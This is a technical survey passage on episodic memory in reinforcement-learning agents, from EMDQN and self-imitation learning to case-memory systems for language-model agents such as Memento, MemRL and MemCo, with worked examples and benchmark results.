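MFEC and NEC read their values directly from memory. In most later hybrids, a separate network estimates the values, and memory changes the network's training target, shifts its output when the agent acts, or limits which actions the agent may take. The agent keeps the network's ability to generalise, but in some of these designs memory can do little to override a bad estimate.

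### A remembered return as a second target

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks*, trained a DQN on two targets at once. Their agent, EMDQN, minimises

$$L = \left(Q_\theta(s,a) - S\right)^2 + \lambda\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - H\right)^2$$

for each recorded step. $S$ is the usual bootstrapped target. $H$ is the highest return the agent has ever observed after taking that action in that state, which it keeps in a table like MFEC's. The table needs an exact match, and if it has no entry for a step, the agent drops the second term.

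The loss is smallest when the network outputs the weighted average $(S + \lambda H)/(1+\lambda)$. With a bootstrapped target $S = 12$, a remembered return $H = 8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this average is $(12 + 4)/1.5 \approx 10.7$. Lin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 on five games, found that larger values hurt performance, and settled on 0.1, which gives 11.6 in this example.

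Even this weak pull can stop a runaway estimate, because it acts in every round of bootstrapping. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's three-state problem, every return is 0, yet each round of fitting multiplies the line's weight by 1.064. Adding remembered returns of 0 with $\lambda = 0.1$ divides that factor by 1.1, so the weight shrinks by about 3% a round. After 100 rounds it is below 4% of its starting value, whereas without the remembered returns it would be almost 500 times its starting value. Lin and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two Atari games. During long training, the DQN's values blew up and its scores collapsed, while EMDQN stayed stable.

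However, the correction does not reach actions the agent hasn't tried. In the corridor, the error began with an arbitrary output of 50 for stepping right on square 1. The table has no entry for that step, so nothing corrects the 50. The table does have an entry of 1.8 for stepping left on square 2, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ this lowers the estimate for that step only from 45 to 41. In most games, EMDQN often found more than 95% of the entries it looked up, but these lookups were for steps the agent had already taken, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of new situations.

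After 40 million frames on 57 Atari games, EMDQN had a median score of 92.8% of human performance, slightly above the 89.0% for prioritised replay in Pritzel and colleagues' comparison. A DQN trained on 200 million frames reached 79.1%. EMDQN's mean score was 528.4%, compared with 151.2% for DQN. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to games where the same states recur, such as Video Pinball and Atlantis.

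EMDQN uses the table, like a replay buffer, only in training. The trained network chooses every action by itself.

### What an observed return can prove

As in the corridor, the best return an agent has observed in a deterministic environment is a lower bound on the optimal value:

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge \max_i R_i(s,a)$$

A recorded return can prove that an estimate is too low, but not that it is too high. If the network's estimate is above every recorded return, the network may be wrong, or the agent may not have found the better route yet. If the network correctly estimated 5.9 for stepping left on square 2 of the corridor, the remembered 1.8 would pull that estimate down to 4.5 with $\lambda = 0.5$. EMDQN's downward pull assumes that the agent has already done about as well as it can from that state, which is more likely after hundreds of varied attempts than after one.

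*Self-imitation learning* uses only the direction that the record can prove. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, added two terms to the training of an agent with a policy network $\pi$ and a value network $V$:

$$L_{policy} = -\log \pi(a|s)\,(R - V(s))_+, \qquad L_{value} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R - V(s))_+^2$$

Here $(x)_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If a past return was 8 and the network estimates 5, training raises the estimate and makes the recorded action more likely. If the network estimates 12, these terms have no effect. Oh and colleagues argue that a return at or below the estimate holds no useful information about the optimal value. This claim is too strong when the record is large, because a hundred different attempts that all returned 8 are decent evidence, though not proof, that the optimal value is below 12.

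On 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score of A2C, a standard policy-learning agent, from 96.1% to 138.7% after 200 million frames. It helped most in games where rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. A2C sometimes got the key by luck but didn't learn to do it reliably, while the self-imitating agent soon repeated this success and went on to find the door. In Venture, the agent had nothing to imitate because it never found a reward.

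Repeating early successes can also keep an agent from finding larger rewards. Oh and colleagues built a small grid in which the agent could take two apples near the start or go on to a key, a door and a treasure. Many agents settled for the apples, including the one with self-imitation alone. Only an agent that combined self-imitation with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states consistently learned to collect everything. In Star Gunner, adding self-imitation to A2C lowered its score from about 57,000 to 31,000.

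When outcomes are random, the *expected* return of any policy is still a lower bound on the optimal value, but a single return can exceed that value. For example, a gamble that returns 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise is worth 1, but after one win both EMDQN and self-imitation push its estimate towards 10.

To show that an estimate is too high, an agent needs another kind of evidence. In *Learning to Play in a Day*, He, Liu and colleagues (2016) constrained a deep Q-network with both lower and upper bounds and report significant gains in speed and accuracy on 49 Atari games. According to Lin and colleagues, the upper bound uses the rewards that came before a step. Suppose, ignoring discounts, that the agent earned 3 on its way from an earlier state to the current one. The earlier state is worth at least 3 plus the value of the current state, so if it is worth no more than 10, the current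 state is worth no more than 7. But the 10 is itself a neural estimate, so the upper bound can be wrong too.

### When a network replaces the table

A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so an exact-match table would be useless to it. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a network. Their method, GEM, keeps recorded episodes and works backwards through each one to compute

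$$R_t = r_t + \gamma \max\left(R_{t+1},\, Q_\theta(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right)$$

The network then learns to output $R_t$. Suppose the rest of a recorded episode is worth 8. If the network estimates 5, the target uses 8, and if it estimates 12, the target uses 12. The record can raise a low estimate but can't lower a high one, and each overestimate selected by the maximum propagates back through the earlier steps of the episode.

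GEM corrects for this with more networks. One network determines how many recorded rewards to count before switching to an estimate, and another supplies the estimate. Suppose the full recorded return is 8, and the first network estimates that stopping after three steps gives 12. If the second network values the same choice at 7, the target is 7. Each of the two is itself a pair of networks, and the lower of the pair's estimates is used. The loss also penalises overestimates more than underestimates.

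Hu and colleagues accept that this can make values too low, because they think overestimates do more damage. But in a deterministic environment, the recorded 8 was proof that the agent could do better than 7, and the correction discards that proof.

On simulated robots, GEM learned faster than SAC, two related methods and a self-imitating agent in most tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it did about as well as they did. It also beat several DQN variants in six Atari games. Self-imitation, which uses raw past returns, improved only marginally on the network agent it was built on, so most of GEM's gain came from generalising over returns. Without the twin networks or the asymmetric loss, GEM severely overestimated values and scored lower, especially on the humanoid, which falls over if it makes a mistake.

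Only the recorded rewards in the targets still tie the network's estimates to experience. If the method switches to an estimate after one step, the target combines one recorded reward with one estimated value, exactly as in Q-learning. The agent doesn't consult memory when it acts, and its network still outputs a value for an unfamiliar state, as a DQN does.

GEM's theoretical guarantee also weakens when returns depend on luck. In a deterministic environment, GEM converges to the optimal values, at least when it uses a table. If luck can raise a return above the optimal value by at most $\mu$, the resulting policy falls short of optimal by at most $2\mu/(1-\gamma)$. For the gamble above, $\mu$ is 9, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound allows a loss of up to 1,800.

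### Mixing memory and network when the agent acts

Changing the training target takes effect slowly, because the network still has to learn from it. Hansen, Sprechmann and colleagues (2018), in *Fast deep reinforcement learning using online adjustments from the past*, instead adjusted the DQN's output as the agent plays. Their *ephemeral value adjustments*, or EVA, use

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,Q_\theta(s,a) + \lambda\,Q_{NP}(s,a)$$

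where $Q_{NP}$ comes from the replay buffer. (The paper's own formula attaches $\lambda$ to the network, but in its experiments $\lambda = 0$ is the plain DQN.) Every 20 steps, the agent finds the stored states nearest to the current one and retrieves the 50 steps that followed each. It works backwards through these sequences, using recorded rewards for the actions it took and the network's estimates for the actions it didn't take. The agent then averages the results for the nearest states and mixes them with the network's output.

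Those network estimates reintroduce the old error. After the single leftward walk in the corridor, the best value on square 1 is the network's 50 for stepping right, so the "remembered" value of stepping left on square 2 is 45. Hansen and colleagues also tested a version that follows the recorded actions and uses an estimate only where the retrieved sequence ends. It would give the correct observed return of 1.8 here, but in Atari it did significantly worse than the DQN and diverged in several games. This version valued every state by what the agent had done there, including its mistakes, and Hansen and colleagues think it relied too heavily on how well the agent had played before.

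In a small grid where the agent collects coins, switching EVA on immediately improved a trained DQN without changing its weights. The benefit levelled off at about $\lambda = 0.4$. On 55 Atari games, EVA sped up learning and raised the final score. It learned faster at first than Double DQN, which uses two networks to reduce overestimation, but its final score was lower. Hansen and colleagues could also gradually reduce $\lambda$ to zero over two million steps without losing performance, because by then the network had learned what the memory could add.

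In EVA, the designer sets a single weight for memory that applies in every state. Hansen and colleagues also tried a kernel-based version that adds the network's estimate as an extra neighbour with a fixed similarity of 0.01. If the only stored case has a similarity of 0.99, memory gets 99% of the weight, but at a similarity of 0.001 it gets 9%. Distant cases are poor guides, so this weighting is sensible for earning reward. It is backwards for a safety check, because it relies most on the network where the agent has the least experience. The kernel version scored no better than the simpler method and required much more computation.

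The agent built by Le and colleagues learns the weight instead. A recurrent network compresses the episode so far into a vector $\tau$ and predicts how each action would change it. The agent looks up the nearest stored vectors and their values, adds a predicted reward, and combines the result with a DQN's estimate:

$$Q(s,a) = f(\tau)\,Q_{mem}(s,a) + Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The gate $f$ is another network, whose output between 0 and 1 multiplies the memory's value. The DQN's value is always added in full, so the result is not a weighted average. If the memory's value is 8, the gate is 1 and the target is 12, the DQN learns to output the remaining 4.

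After 10 million Atari frames, this agent had a median score of 117.2%, compared with 54.6% for NEC on the same amount of data and 92.8% for EMDQN on four times as much data. In noisy versions of simple control tasks, combining the memory with the DQN worked well even though the memory did badly by itself, and a learned gate combined them better than fixed weights. The agent relied mainly on memory at first and gradually shifted to the DQN.

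Here a network, the gate, controls when memory affects the estimate, and like any other network it can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Training adjusts the gate to reduce the difference between each estimate and its bootstrapped target. If both are wrong by the same amount, the difference is small and training doesn't push the gate to rely more on memory. The high scores therefore don't show that the gate would rely on memory when the DQN fails.

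*Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) keeps an MFEC-style table and a DQN separate and lets one or the other control each whole episode. During training, the agent picks between them at random. The probability of picking the table falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on a preset schedule, because the table learns fast but keeps overvaluing lucky outcomes. In evaluation, the agent uses whichever system had the higher average score over its last 50 training episodes.

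In five simplified Atari games, the combined agent improved as fast as the table early in training, and in most games its final score matched or beat those of the DQN and EMDQN. The table and the DQN both learned from all the data, with mixed results. In Breakout, sharing data raised the table's final score from 3 to 6. In Asterix, where touching an enemy is fatal, training on the table's episodes made the DQN worse. The table had probably stored a few lucky escapes, which the agent kept trying to repeat when it followed the table.

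One advantage of choosing by recent scores is that they are real returns, not estimates. But they are averaged over whole episodes, so they can't show whether the DQN is wrong in the agent's current state. *Agentic Episodic Control* chooses at the level of individual states, using a module that recognises critical states and decides whether to use the memory there or keep exploring.

### Keeping an offline policy near the record

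In offline learning, the agent can't test its value estimates by acting, so many methods restrict its choice of actions. One simple method, TD3+BC, penalizes departures from the action recorded in the same state. This keeps the agent from choosing actions far from the data, but it also ties it to the recorded action even when that action was bad.

Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance to the whole record. For a state $s$ and a proposed action $a$, their method, PRDC, finds the nearest recorded pair $(\hat{s},\hat{a})$:

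$$d(s,a) = \min_{(\hat{s},\hat{a})\in D} \sqrt{\beta^2\lVert s-\hat{s}\rVert^2 + \lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert^2}$$

Training then adjusts the policy to raise the estimated value of its actions and lower this distance. Like the distance penalty in DeepAveragers, this penalty discourages unfamiliar choices. However, it acts on a policy network during training, and the agent does not look anything up afterwards.

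The number $\beta$ sets how much a difference in state counts relative to a difference in action. Suppose the policy proposes a step of +1 in a state where the only recorded action is −1, and a neighbouring state one unit away has a recorded +1. The same-state record is at distance 2 and the neighbour's is at distance $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, the neighbour's record is nearer and the penalty does not change the proposed action. If $\beta$ is 3, the same-state record is nearer and the penalty pulls the policy towards −1. As $\beta$ grows without limit, PRDC becomes the same-state rule.

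Ran and colleagues tested this on a line of 102 cells with the goal at the right-hand end. In the hardest dataset, all recorded steps from even-numbered cells went left, as did 99% of those from odd-numbered cells. TD3+BC learned to go left everywhere, while PRDC learned to go right everywhere and reached the goal in all 50 test episodes. The task suits PRDC because the best action is the same in every state. Suppose instead that there were a trapdoor just to the right of one even-numbered cell, and the people collecting the data had avoided it. The lack of rightward steps from that cell would then be a sign of danger, but PRDC would still fill in the missing action from neighbouring cells.

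On standard benchmarks of simulated robots, PRDC had the best score on 13 of 18 tasks. It improved most over TD3+BC when the data came from mediocre policies or the agent had to piece together a route. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert's performance.

| Dataset | TD3+BC | PRDC |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, mediocre data | 59.3 | 100.3 |
| Running robot, mediocre data | 48.3 | 63.5 |
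| Two-legged walker, mediocre and expert data | 110.1 | 111.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze | 0.0 | 82.8 |

On the one-legged robot, values of $\beta$ between 1 and 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 did not. At 0.1, the policy could use actions from almost any state. Ran and colleagues also compared value estimates with returns from simulated runs and found that PRDC largely removed the overestimation that appeared without the penalty.

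Their theorem explains why. If the distance $d$ is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, and both the learned values and the data-collecting policy change smoothly, then the value estimate for the agent's action stays close to that for an action the data collector might have taken. But the bound on $d$ is hard to meet in states far from the record, because $d$ is at least $\beta$ times the distance to the nearest recorded state, whatever the agent does. Training applies the penalty only in recorded states, so nothing restrains the policy in new states after deployment.

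A more recent method works on the bootstrapped target, where the overestimates start. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the target to use only actions within a distance $\epsilon$ of one recorded in the same state:

$$C_N(s) = \{\tilde{a} : \lVert \tilde{a} - a \rVert \le \epsilon,\ (s,a) \in D\}$$

If the record holds a step of −1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, the agent may consider steps from −1 to −0.7. It can adjust the recorded action but can't use a different one from a neighbouring state. This rule would keep the agent from considering the steps missing from the data near the trapdoor, but the same restriction would prevent it from solving the hardest version of Ran and colleagues' line task.

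### Remembering failures

PRDC keeps an agent near its record. If the record contains only failures, the agent should do the opposite. *Learning From Failures* describes a memory, FEMA, that stores the last steps of episodes in which a simulated robot fell or crashed, and no successes at all. At each step of training, the agent

1. samples several candidate actions, usually 5 or 10, from its policy;
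2. retrieves remembered failures that began from similar states, and keeps those with the lowest returns;
3. gives each candidate the score $D_i - \lambda_{risk}\,\rho_i$, where $D_i$ is its distance from those failures and $\rho_i$ is a network's estimate of its risk;
4. takes the candidate with the highest score.

The score doesn't include the action's estimated value, so the policy has to propose good actions. The memory only steers the agent away from actions that resemble past accidents.

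FEMA improved sample efficiency by an average of 33% across three learning algorithms and four simulated robots, with gains ranging from 2% to 62%. With one algorithm, the humanoid stayed up for an average of 829 steps early in training, compared with 431 without the memory. A policy trained with FEMA also enabled a real two-legged robot to climb a flight of stairs in about 7 seconds. The policy trained without it performed so poorly in simulation that it was never tested on the robot, so the real-world test has no comparison.

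Performance depends heavily on how similar a state must be to trigger a retrieval. On the one-legged robot, a strict threshold of 0.01 slowed early learning because the agent rarely retrieved anything from memory. A loose threshold of 0.50 lowered the best score because the agent avoided actions that only slightly resembled a past failure.

FEMA trains its risk network only on failures. The network can rank dangerous moments by risk, but it has no examples of safe actions from which to learn where danger begins. The memory also cannot help predict accidents until some have happened. Failures are easy to collect in simulation, where FEMA trained 4,096 copies of the stair-climbing robot in parallel and updated the memory after every 2,500 failures.

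## Past cases as memory for language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far had to learn their tasks from scratch, but a large language model can attempt almost any task that a person can describe in words. Its users often can't change its weights or would rather not, but they can give it a case memory. After each task, the agent stores the task, what it did and the result. For a new task, it retrieves a few similar cases and places them in the prompt. The weights stay the same, so everything the agent learns is in the case memory.

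Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, describe such an agent by averaging the language model's behaviour over the cases it might retrieve. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ is then

$$P(a) = \sum_i \mu_i\, p_i(a)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the probability of retrieving case $i$ for the present task, and $p_i(a)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ after reading that case. Suppose the agent retrieves one case 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If the model chooses a certain action with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, it chooses that action 69% of the time overall.

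In episodic control, the weighted average is over stored returns, so it can't fall outside their range. Here the average is over the model's responses $p_i$ to the cases, and those responses aren't limited to what the cases contain. The model may follow a case, ignore it or misapply it, for example by looking for a microwave in a kitchen that only has a stove. A developer can inspect and adjust the retrieval probabilities $\mu_i$, but each $p_i$ is still the output of a neural network.

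### Memento: learning which cases help

Memento is a research agent that answers questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. One language model, GPT-4.1, plans the work, and another carries out the steps. Only the planner reads the memory of past cases, each of which holds a task, the plan, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure.

The simpler version of the agent retrieves the cases whose task descriptions are most similar to the new one. The other version trains a small network to predict how likely a case is to help with a task. If the network gives a case the rating $q$, between 0 and 1, training minimises

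$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log q & \text{if the plan succeeded} \\ -\log(1-q) & \text{if the plan failed} \end{cases}$$

If the network rates a case at 0.8, the loss is 1.61 when the plan fails and 0.22 when it succeeds. Training therefore lowers the ratings of cases that the planner read before failing. Zhou and colleagues also derive a version that rates a case by a kernel-weighted average over its past uses, much as NEC rates an action. They didn't need this version because their agent makes only one plan per task, so they used the network, which rates any pair of task and case, including pairs the agent has never tried.

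A judging model scored the agent's answers to seven collections of factual questions at 72.2 without cases and 80.4 with them. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 17.4 to 24.4. In a separate test of how many cases to retrieve, one case raised the score on the factual questions from 72.2 to 77.9, four cases gave 78.5, and 32 gave 78.1. Since a single case gave most of the benefit, it may have helped mainly by showing the planner what a good plan looks like. Comparing the retrieved case with a randomly chosen one would test this.

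The learning curve is less impressive. Over five passes through the questions, the agent with learned retrieval improved from 80.5 to 85.4. The agent without cases also improved, from 78.7 to 84.5, so most of the rise did not come from the cases, which added only about a point by the end. Learned retrieval finished 0.6 points ahead of retrieval by similarity alone.

Memento also reached 87.9% on the public questions of GAIA, a test of long tasks that require tools. It had three attempts per question, and its memory grew over three passes. In another experiment, the same pair of models scored 70.9% with one attempt. Memento scored 79.4% on GAIA's hidden questions, using cases collected from the public ones. None of these figures isolates the memory's contribution.

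The best evidence that cases help with new tasks comes from an experiment in which the agent stored cases from four of the question collections and answered questions from the other three. The cases improved its scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The new questions differed in style and subject, but the agent still answered them by searching the web, so the old plans remained relevant.

### MemRL: a running score for each memory

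Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, store the rating in the record itself. Each entry has an *intent* (an embedding of the task), an *experience* (an account of what the agent did) and a *utility* (a number for how well tasks have gone when the agent used this entry). The agent first collects entries whose intents are similar enough to the new task. If there are none, the model works without memory. Otherwise the agent ranks the candidates by

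$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

The hats mean that similarity and utility are measured in standard deviations from their averages. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the paper's setting, an entry one standard deviation above average in similarity and one below in utility scores 0. It ranks below an entry of average similarity whose utility is one standard deviation above average, which scores 0.5.

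After the task, the agent updates the utility of every entry it placed in the prompt:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Suppose an entry has a utility of 0.5, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the task succeeds with a reward of 1. The new utility is $0.5 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.55$. With a reward of 0, it would have dropped to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues use a step size of 0.3 and start every entry at 0.

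This rule avoids the main weakness of MFEC's maximum, which is that a lucky result is never revised down. If the tasks and the model's behaviour don't change, the expected utility converges on the average reward. With a step size of 0.3, the initial error falls to under 3% of its original size after ten uses. But the average covers every task for which the agent retrieved the entry, so a method that always works on one kind of file and always fails on another will have a middling utility for both.

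The agent also places three or five entries in the prompt at once and moves all their utilities towards the same reward, whether or not each one helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and a more dangerous one. If the test for success accepts a wrong result, a bad method gains a high utility and the agent uses it more often.

The agent first went through the same tasks ten times. On all but one of the benchmarks, it then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows success rates after the last pass and on the new tasks.

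| Benchmark | Repeated tasks, no memory | Repeated tasks, MemRL | New tasks, no memory | New tasks, similarity only | New tasks, MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 48.5% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| Operating-system commands | 67.4% | 78.8% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| Database queries | 86.0% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.7% | 94.9% | 83.6% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
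| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7% | 57.0% | – | – | – |

MemRL's improvement in coding shrank from 11 points on repeated tasks to 2.3 on new ones. Its database and household skills transferred much better, but retrieving by similarity alone achieved most of the same improvement. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, had 140 new tasks, so MemRL's 2.9-point lead there amounts to four tasks.

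Even on repeated tasks, some of the improvement comes from having more attempts. Across the five benchmarks, an agent without memory solved an average of 74.3% of tasks at least once in ten independent attempts, compared with 79.8% for MemRL in ten passes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain on Humanity's Last Exam to memorisation, since its questions have little in common. They also gave the memory from that exam to a weaker model, Qwen3-235B, whose score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. They conclude that the memory holds problem-solving patterns any model can use. The simpler explanation is that the weaker model found solutions to the same exam in the memory.

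The utilities are still informative. Tasks succeeded 21.5% of the time when the agent used entries from the lowest utility band, and 88.1% when it used entries from the highest. About 12% of the entries in the highest band describe failures, presumably because a near miss can show the model what to do differently.

### Episodic control with states described in text

Yan, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models*, reuse episodic control almost unchanged except for the key. Their agent combines MFEC's maximum rule, which overvalues actions that once had a lucky outcome, with NEC's weighted average over the 20 nearest entries. The key is a single vector that a text encoder produces from a written description of the state and action, so what the agent learned about picking up a cup can also inform its estimate for picking up a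 mug.

In a small cooking game with about 1,000 possible state-action pairs, a table with only 100 entries beat a DQN. ALFWorld, which offers up to 50 actions at each step, was too hard for either alone. Yan and colleagues therefore had a language model propose five or ten actions, and the agent chose among them using the table's values, usually favouring higher ones. Those values are still averages of observed returns, so this agent is closer to a plain lookup than Memento or MemRL.

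In the strongest version, the researchers occasionally fine-tuned the language model on actions from the table, weighting each by $e^{Q/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.5$, for example, an action that returned 1 counts about seven times as much as one that returned 0.

A further experiment tested the components separately on one class of ALFWorld tasks, with five proposed actions per step. Adding the table to the original language model raised success from 10% to 65% on training tasks, but only from 19% to 22% on new tasks. With more proposals per step, the original model with the table reached at most 35% on new tasks. Fine-tuning improved success on new tasks far more, to 59% without the table.

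Adding the table to the fine-tuned model raised success on new tasks from 59% to 81%, while adding a DQN's values left it at 59%. The table seems to generalise better than the DQN here, but its advantage over the fine-tuned model alone fell from 22 points to 3 when the model proposed 15 actions instead of five.

### New to the weights or new to the memory

A benchmark's "unseen" tasks may be very similar to its training tasks. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on ALFWorld's training tasks. The model solved 94.1% of the standard test tasks without any memory, compared with 89.6% for the benchmark's own rule-based expert.

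For a harder test, the researchers split the task types into easy and hard and fine-tuned only on the easy ones. The memory held complete recordings of a scripted expert's attempts, including some failures, and the agent retrieved two recordings for each task. The table shows success on the 61 hard ALFWorld tasks.

| Model | Cases, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, no cases | Cases only after fine-tuning | Cases during and after fine-tuning |
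|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 54.1% | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Ministral succeeded on 98.6% of the easy tasks but did poorly on the hard ones. Gemma gained almost nothing from retrieved cases until its training included them. Some models evidently lack the skill of using retrieved cases well but can learn it. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, training with retrieved cases raised Ministral's success on hard tasks from 15.6% to 42.2%, but Gemma's stayed at about 6%.

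The models had not been trained on the hard tasks, but their memory contained recordings of hard tasks. Without fine-tuning or recordings, Ministral solved none of the hard ALFWorld tasks. With recordings of easy tasks only, it solved between 4% and 11%, depending on how the agent retrieved them. With recordings of hard tasks, it solved between 34% and 66%. The apparent generalisation is therefore largely the ability to follow a relevant example.

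Ferraz and colleagues also tested the effect of making the memory worse. The model trained with cases still performed well when the memory held only five recordings for each type of hard task, or when the recordings came from a larger language model that made more mistakes than the expert. With an empty memory, it lost its advantage over the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

In one variation, the agent's only case was a record of its own first attempt, made without memory. All 61 of Ministral's first attempts in ALFWorld had failed, but giving it the record of each failure substantially improved its second attempt. In ScienceWorld, giving the agent the record of its own attempt made it do worse.

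Retrieving new cases at every step was less reliable than retrieving them once. When the untrained Ministral model drew four cases from the full memory, refreshing them at every step lowered success on hard ALFWorld tasks from 65.0% to 55.7%. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of what it was doing, because its earlier actions remain in the prompt while the cases that guided them disappear.

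### When the model copies mistakes

Language-model agents tend to reproduce the behaviour in the cases they retrieve, which *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls *experience following*. The paper identifies two resulting problems: *error propagation*, in which mistakes in old records carry over into new runs, and *misaligned experience replay*, in which the agent follows stored runs that are poor guides to the present task.

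Errors can multiply if the agent stores everything it does. Suppose it enters a date in the wrong format while making a booking, nobody notices, and it stores the run as a success. On the next booking, it retrieves that run, makes the same error and stores a second bad example. Both examples closely match every later booking, so the agent may retrieve them instead of correct ones.

A table of returns handles known failures better than a prompt containing past cases. A low return reduces the average for that action, so the agent becomes less likely to choose it, without having to interpret the failure. In a prompt, a failed run is still an example of what to do. It works as a warning only if the agent has labelled it correctly and the model uses the label.

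To address this, the study has the agent store only selected runs and delete some of those already in memory. Across three agents with different tasks, this improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies. It also helped when the tasks changed over time and when memory was limited. But selection needs a reliable way to tell good runs from bad ones, and a test that misses an error once can miss it again.

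### Sharing memory between environments

Careful selection can't help an agent when neither it nor any other agent has relevant experience. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets several agents pool what they have learned in different environments. Each agent uses a local memory for details that are useful in only one environment, such as the location of a kettle in a particular kitchen. When a rule applies more widely, such as filling a kettle before heating it, which holds in most kitchens, the agent rewrites it without specific objects and places so that other agents can use it.

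A rule enters the shared memory only if enough episodes support it. Let $s$ be the number of episodes that either supported or contradicted the rule, and $\rho$ the share that supported it. MemCo computes the lower end of a confidence interval for that share:

$$W = \frac{s\rho + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{s\rho(1-\rho) + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{s + z^2}, \qquad z \approx 1.645$$

It admits the rule if $W$ is at least 0.35. One success in one episode gives 0.27, which is too low, while two out of two gives 0.43, which is enough. Two out of three gives only 0.25, and three out of four just passes with 0.36. The standard is lenient, but it excludes rules that rest on a single lucky run. Using the plain share $\rho$ with the same threshold admitted 736 rules instead of 426 and lowered success in new room layouts by 1.4 points.

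When the agent acts, it discards memories whose conditions contradict the current state and ranks the rest by how well they match the state, the stage of the task and the goal. With MemCo, the Qwen3-32B model completed 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks in layouts the agents had never visited, compared with 79.7% without memory and 87.2% with G-Memory, the best competing system. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, MemCo raised success from 46.3% to 82.8%. With GPT-4o-mini, it reached 50.0%, barely ahead of G-Memory's 49.3%.

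In this comparison, which used Qwen3-32B, MemRL scored 77.9%, slightly below the model with no memory. This result conflicts with the 14-point gain that Zhang and colleagues reported on new ALFWorld tasks. The two experiments used different models and collected their memories differently, and researchers may not tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. Still, a gain from case memory in one set-up may not carry over to another.

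Liao and colleagues also tested the two memories separately with Qwen3-32B. In new layouts, the agent scored 89.6% with local memory alone, 97.1% with shared memory alone, and 97.9% with both, so the general rules in shared memory achieved nearly the full result on their own. Replacing MemCo's adaptive selection with five local and five shared records in every prompt lowered the score in new layouts by 16 points, even though the model had more text to draw on.

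These tests used new layouts but familiar kinds of task, and the procedure for removing specific names relies on a mapping designed for each benchmark. On ScienceWorld, which was harder, MemCo raised success from 13.8% to 30.5%, so the agent still failed most of the tasks.

### What graph-structured memories link together

MemCo stores each agent's local experience as a graph whose nodes are observations, actions and environment feedback, and whose links show the order in which they occurred. When two episodes share an observation or action, the agent merges the matching nodes. Every link therefore represents a sequence that occurred, like an observed transition in the memory graphs for navigation.

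*REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) builds a different kind of graph from conversations and documents. A language model writes *gists*, short dated summaries of events, and extracts facts as a subject, a relation and an object. The graph links each gist to the phrases that came from the same passage, each subject to its object, and gists whose embeddings are similar. An agent follows these links to collect evidence for an answer. It can't plan a route along them, because they don't show that one situation can lead to another. The researchers tested the system on answering questions, not on acting.

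### Replacing episodes with summaries

Summaries save space. For one set of questions about long conversations, the whole conversation takes up an average of 26,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the prompt. REMem uses about 900 if it retrieves once, or 9,000 if it searches in several steps.

REMem's summaries also worked better than raw text. On the conversation questions, REMem scored 77.5 with a single retrieval, while an agent that retrieved the original messages scored 73.0. On questions about the timing of events, REMem scored 89.6 with several retrieval steps, compared with 80.4 for retrieving the original text.

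Mem0, another system based on summaries, scored only 49.7 and 41.0 on the same two tests. According to Shu and colleagues, Mem0 extracts many statements and then discards most of them, while REMem keeps all the statements it extracts, even when they contradict each other. When the researchers removed the gists from REMem and kept only the extracted facts, its score on the conversation questions dropped from 76.2 to 48.9.

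Evidence from agents that act is harder to interpret. Ferraz and colleagues collected published ALFWorld results that all used the same small model. Systems that store summaries or reflections, such as Mem0, A-MEM and Reflexion, solved between 34% and 43% of the tasks, while their own agent solved 83.6% using complete recordings. But the set-ups differed between papers, and the recordings came from a scripted expert, so the quality of the experience may explain much of the gap.

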